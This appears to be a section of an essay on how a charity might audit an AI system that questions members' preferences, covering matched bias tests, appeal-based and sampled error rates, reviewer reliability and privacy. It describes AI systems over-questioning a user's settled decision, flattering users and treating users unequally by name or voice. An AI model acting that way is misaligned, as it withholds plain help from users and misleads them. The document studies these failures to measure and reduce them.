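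### When the procedure wears her out

In a third version, Helen's husband is kind and her mind is made up. She nursed her own mother and considers this kind of care an honour. Over three weeks she asks for the email, a rota, a letter to her doctor and a list of stairlift suppliers. The system treats each request as a new decision, so each one produces a question and a notice. By the end of the month, Helen has read four times that her wish may not be her own.

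She might complain, or she might learn to write only "polite email declining job". In that case the flags would stop, which would look like success in the charity's figures. But her requests would no longer mention her back, so the model wouldn't tell her about hoists.

Asking once about each decision works only if the system recognises that all four messages are about the same decision. Helen should also be able to turn off questions about caring for her in-laws. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) similarly proposes letting disabled users of AI assistants turn off protective boilerplate for conditions they name. The most common failure it reports is that an assistant recommended something the user had already said they couldn't do. The paper suggests checking each recommendation against the limits a user has stated. If the assistant told Helen to take the promotion and do the lifting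 at weekends, it would fail this check.

Notices can also drive people away. In a survey of 1,000 people, *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (2026) found that infrequent chatbot users were the most hesitant about systems inferring their attributes without telling them, and the most likely to stop using a chatbot when they learnt of it. The charity should still disclose its flags, but it should count the members who leave after a notice as well as those who object.

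The charity needs a comparison group to find out whether questioning does harm. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a suitable design. It randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The charity could similarly skip the question for a random half of flagged members who show no sign of danger, and give both halves the same information. It could then compare how many in each half finish their task, come back, or stop mentioning their families.

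### Testing for unequal treatment

The charity should measure how often the system questions or overrides members, broken down by language, religion, gender and disability. Rates from ordinary use can mislead, because one group may send more requests about leaving work than another. Matched tests, such as sending the same message with a different surname, avoid this problem.

In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) propose a general method for such tests, which can signal who is asking through a name, a writing style or a stated identity. They tried it by putting Chilean names that signal high or low social status before requests for advice in Spanish. Most differences were small, but some were clearer in employment advice. GPT-4o mini wrote more positively to people with high-status names, while Qwen-2.5 wrote more positively to people with low-status names.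 A newer Qwen model showed no significant difference of this kind. The charity therefore has to repeat its tests whenever it changes models.

The audit should also use several kinds of cue. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compares names, explicit statements of identity and conversation histories, and finds that the results depend on which one signals the user's identity. It considers histories the most realistic, since every request after the first in a conversation comes with one. The speaker's voice is another cue. *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination* found that models which accept audio shifted towards gender stereotypes based on voice alone, and did so more than in text.

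An audit should check more than refusals and overrides. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 with 30 requests for career advice, each sent from eight stated identities. Neither model refused anyone, but GPT-4 hedged more when it advised younger men. An audit that counted only refusals would have missed this pattern, though it may not last, since the models are old and the researchers collected only one answer per combination. For Helen's message, the reviewer should also compare the questions the model asks, the options it lists and any changes to the email.

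Suppose the model questions 30 of 100 test messages in which Helen says she is Sikh, and 12 of 100 in which she mentions no religion. The gap is 18 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 7 to 29, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The reviewer should still try other requests, because a single request may contain a phrase the model handles unusually badly.

### What appeals leave out

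Matched tests show how the model treats invented users. To estimate how often it is wrong about real users, the charity has to check real cases, including those nobody complained about.

Suppose the system flags 10,000 preferences in a year and 800 users object. The system removes each flag as soon as the user objects, and a reviewer later decides whether the flag was a mistake. Reviewers agree with 600 of the 800 users. If the charity counted only these 600 mistakes, it would report an error rate of 6 percent.

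The other 9,200 users said nothing. Reviewers check a random 400 of these silent cases and find that the system was wrong in 160, or 40 percent. Applied to all the silent cases, that gives

0.40 × 9,200 = 3,680 further errors

A different random sample of 400 would have given a somewhat different figure. The standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 400), or about 2.45 percentage points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the true share is probably between 35.2 and 44.8 percent, or roughly 3,240 to 4,120 errors. Adding the 600 successful objections brings the best estimate to 4,280 errors, about 43 percent of all the questioned preferences, so appeals revealed only about one error in seven.

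Appeals can also make the worst-treated group look like the best-treated one. Suppose that the charity has switched the flag on for its Punjabi-speaking members, who rarely object, and that the same totals divide as follows.

| | English speakers | Punjabi speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences questioned | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Objections | 780 | 20 |
| Objections upheld | 585 | 15 |
| Error rate from appeals alone | 6.5% | 1.5% |
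| Silent cases checked | 357 | 43 |
| Silent cases found wrong | 132 | 28 |
| Error rate including the sample | about 40% | about 65% |

The figure for Punjabi speakers is rough because there are only 43 silent cases, and the interval for those cases runs from about 51 to 79 percent. The charity should check more cases from small groups, then weight the results so that those groups don't count for too much in the overall figure. Estimating the Punjabi speakers' rate to within five points would take about 350 cases if the group were large, but somewhat fewer here because there are only 980.

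### Who decides that a silent case was wrong

The calculation's weakest point is that it depends on a reviewer being able to recognise an error from only the message that the model had.

Outsiders are poor judges even of simpler states of mind. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 people to label the emotions in their own social media posts, then asked other people and five language models to label the same 729 posts. They measured agreement with the writers' own labels using kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. The models did better than the human raters on most emotions, and human raters who shared the writer's age group, gender and race did better than those who didn't.

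Agreement between reviewers doesn't solve this problem. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) cites earlier research on speech in which observers agreed with one another more than with the speaker. Two charity workers might likewise agree that Helen sounds oppressed because they share an idea of what oppression sounds like.

Mistakes by reviewers can matter more than chance in the sample. Let *w* be the true share of silent cases in which the flag was wrong. Suppose reviewers recognise 80 percent of wrong flags but also call 20 percent of sound flags wrong. They would then report 40 percent if

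0.8*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*) = 0.4

This gives *w* = 1/3, or about 3,070 errors. If they recognised only 60 percent of wrong flags and mislabelled 10 percent of sound ones, the same report would imply *w* = 0.6, or 5,520 errors. Both figures fall outside the interval of 3,240 to 4,120, which accounts only for random sampling error.

A panel of members with similar families would probably interpret Helen's message better than the staff would, though she may not want her neighbours on it. Helen has the most information, but her saying that the flag was wrong would be no more conclusive than an objection, because a deferential or frightened member would say the same.

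The charity can reduce the problem by separating three meanings of "wrong". The model may have misread the message or applied the rule to a situation it doesn't cover, or Helen's wish may have been her own all along. Reviewers can settle the first two from the text and the rule. If 90 of the 160 errors were of these two kinds, about 2,070 of the 3,680 would still count as errors whatever anyone believed about authenticity. For the third, the charity should report what members say and how many didn't answer, and shouldn't present a reviewer's opinion as the truth.

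### Asking again weeks later

A member's reaction on the day may not last. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute trial in which 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. About 95 percent completed a second survey two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed their health, careers or relationships, 76 percent reported following GPT-4o's advice, compared with 60 percent of a control group who had talked about hobbies. Getting personal advice lowered well-being for a time but made no lasting difference compared with the control group.

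Other effects appear only later. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) found no significant difference in people's sense of autonomy or competence at the end of a break from AI, but found a significant difference two weeks later. The charity should therefore measure at both times.

About three weeks after the email, it could ask Helen: "We asked about your back before giving you your email. Are you glad we asked, do you wish we hadn't, or did it make no difference?" It should ask separately how she feels about turning down the job. She may regret that because the care is harder than she expected, but such regret wouldn't show that her original wish was inauthentic.

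Few services will hear from 95 percent of their users. Suppose the charity asks 1,000 members whether they were glad of the question, 300 reply, and 240 say yes. That is 80 percent of the replies, but the share of all 1,000 could be between 24 and 94 percent, depending on what the other 700 think. Members who were annoyed by the question may be the least likely to reply.

### Cases the system should have questioned

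If the charity audits only the preferences that the system questioned, a system can get a perfect score by never questioning anyone. The charity also has to look for users who needed a question or an offer of help and didn't get one.

Advice on careers and relationships is an ordinary use of chatbots. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* reports that about 6 percent of the conversations in an Anthropic study asked for personal guidance, and 26 percent of those concerned work. Anthropic's classifier found sycophancy, which includes failing to push back or speak frankly, in 9 percent of guidance conversations, but in 25 percent of those on relationships and 38 percent of those on spirituality (study quoted in Willison, 2026). Helen's request touches on subjects where models may be especially reluctant to disagree, although agreeing too readily isn't the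 same as missing an inauthentic preference.

Training can change this. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. But a model that learns to push back more may also question more people who have made up their minds, so the charity should track both errors together.

Random checks are a slow way to find missed cases. If one unflagged request in 2,000 should have prompted a question, a random sample of 400 would contain no such requests about 82 percent of the time. The reviewer can learn more from requests that nearly triggered a flag, cases that domestic violence services report, and planted test messages. The second version of Helen's message is a good test because she says her husband controls her pay. The safeguard fails this test if the assistant writes the email and the trained person never hears about her.

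### The privacy cost of the records

To compare error rates by religion or disability, the charity needs to know which members are religious or disabled. It would then hold a file that links these facts to doubts about members' judgment. Abeliuk and colleagues want more collections of real conversations that include information about the users, but acknowledge that gathering them raises concerns about consent and about strangers identifying the users.

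Removing names from logs may not protect the people in them. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) examines whether language models can work out people's age, gender and nationality from anonymized logs. It reports that users whose behaviour fits a model's stereotypes are exposed quickly, even by routine questions. Helen's messages about her back, her job and her husband's parents could identify her to anyone at her firm.

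Some auditors ask users to donate their conversations. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), which studies health privacy, draws on 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. The donors consented, gave their age, gender and country, and uploaded their full histories. An automated process removed identifying details. Donation lets outsiders study a product without waiting for the company to share its data. But a woman whose husband reads her messages is unlikely to donate her conversations, which also contain other people's secrets.

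A company can instead involve selected outsiders in the audit. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Working from summaries can limit what researchers see. Sharma and colleagues, for example, studied patterns across conversations through a tool that groups and summarises them. A reviewer could learn from a summary that the system often questions carers, but would need Helen's actual words to decide whether it misread her.

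The charity can avoid much of the cost by choosing the least intrusive source for each measure:

- Matched tests with invented users can compare religions and disabilities without anyone's real data.
- The service already knows which language a member writes in, so it can compare languages without asking her anything.
- For the follow-up survey, it can make questions about religion and disability voluntary, and store the answers apart from her account.
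- It can draw the random sample each month, with members' permission for a person to read their messages, then delete the quoted phrases and flags for everyone who has no open challenge.
- It shouldn't publish figures for very small groups, because "three disabled Punjabi-speaking carers" could be enough to identify them.

Deleting records this quickly prevents anyone from rechecking an old case if a new kind of error is discovered. Quick deletion is still worth it for members like Helen in the second version, because the record itself could put them in danger.
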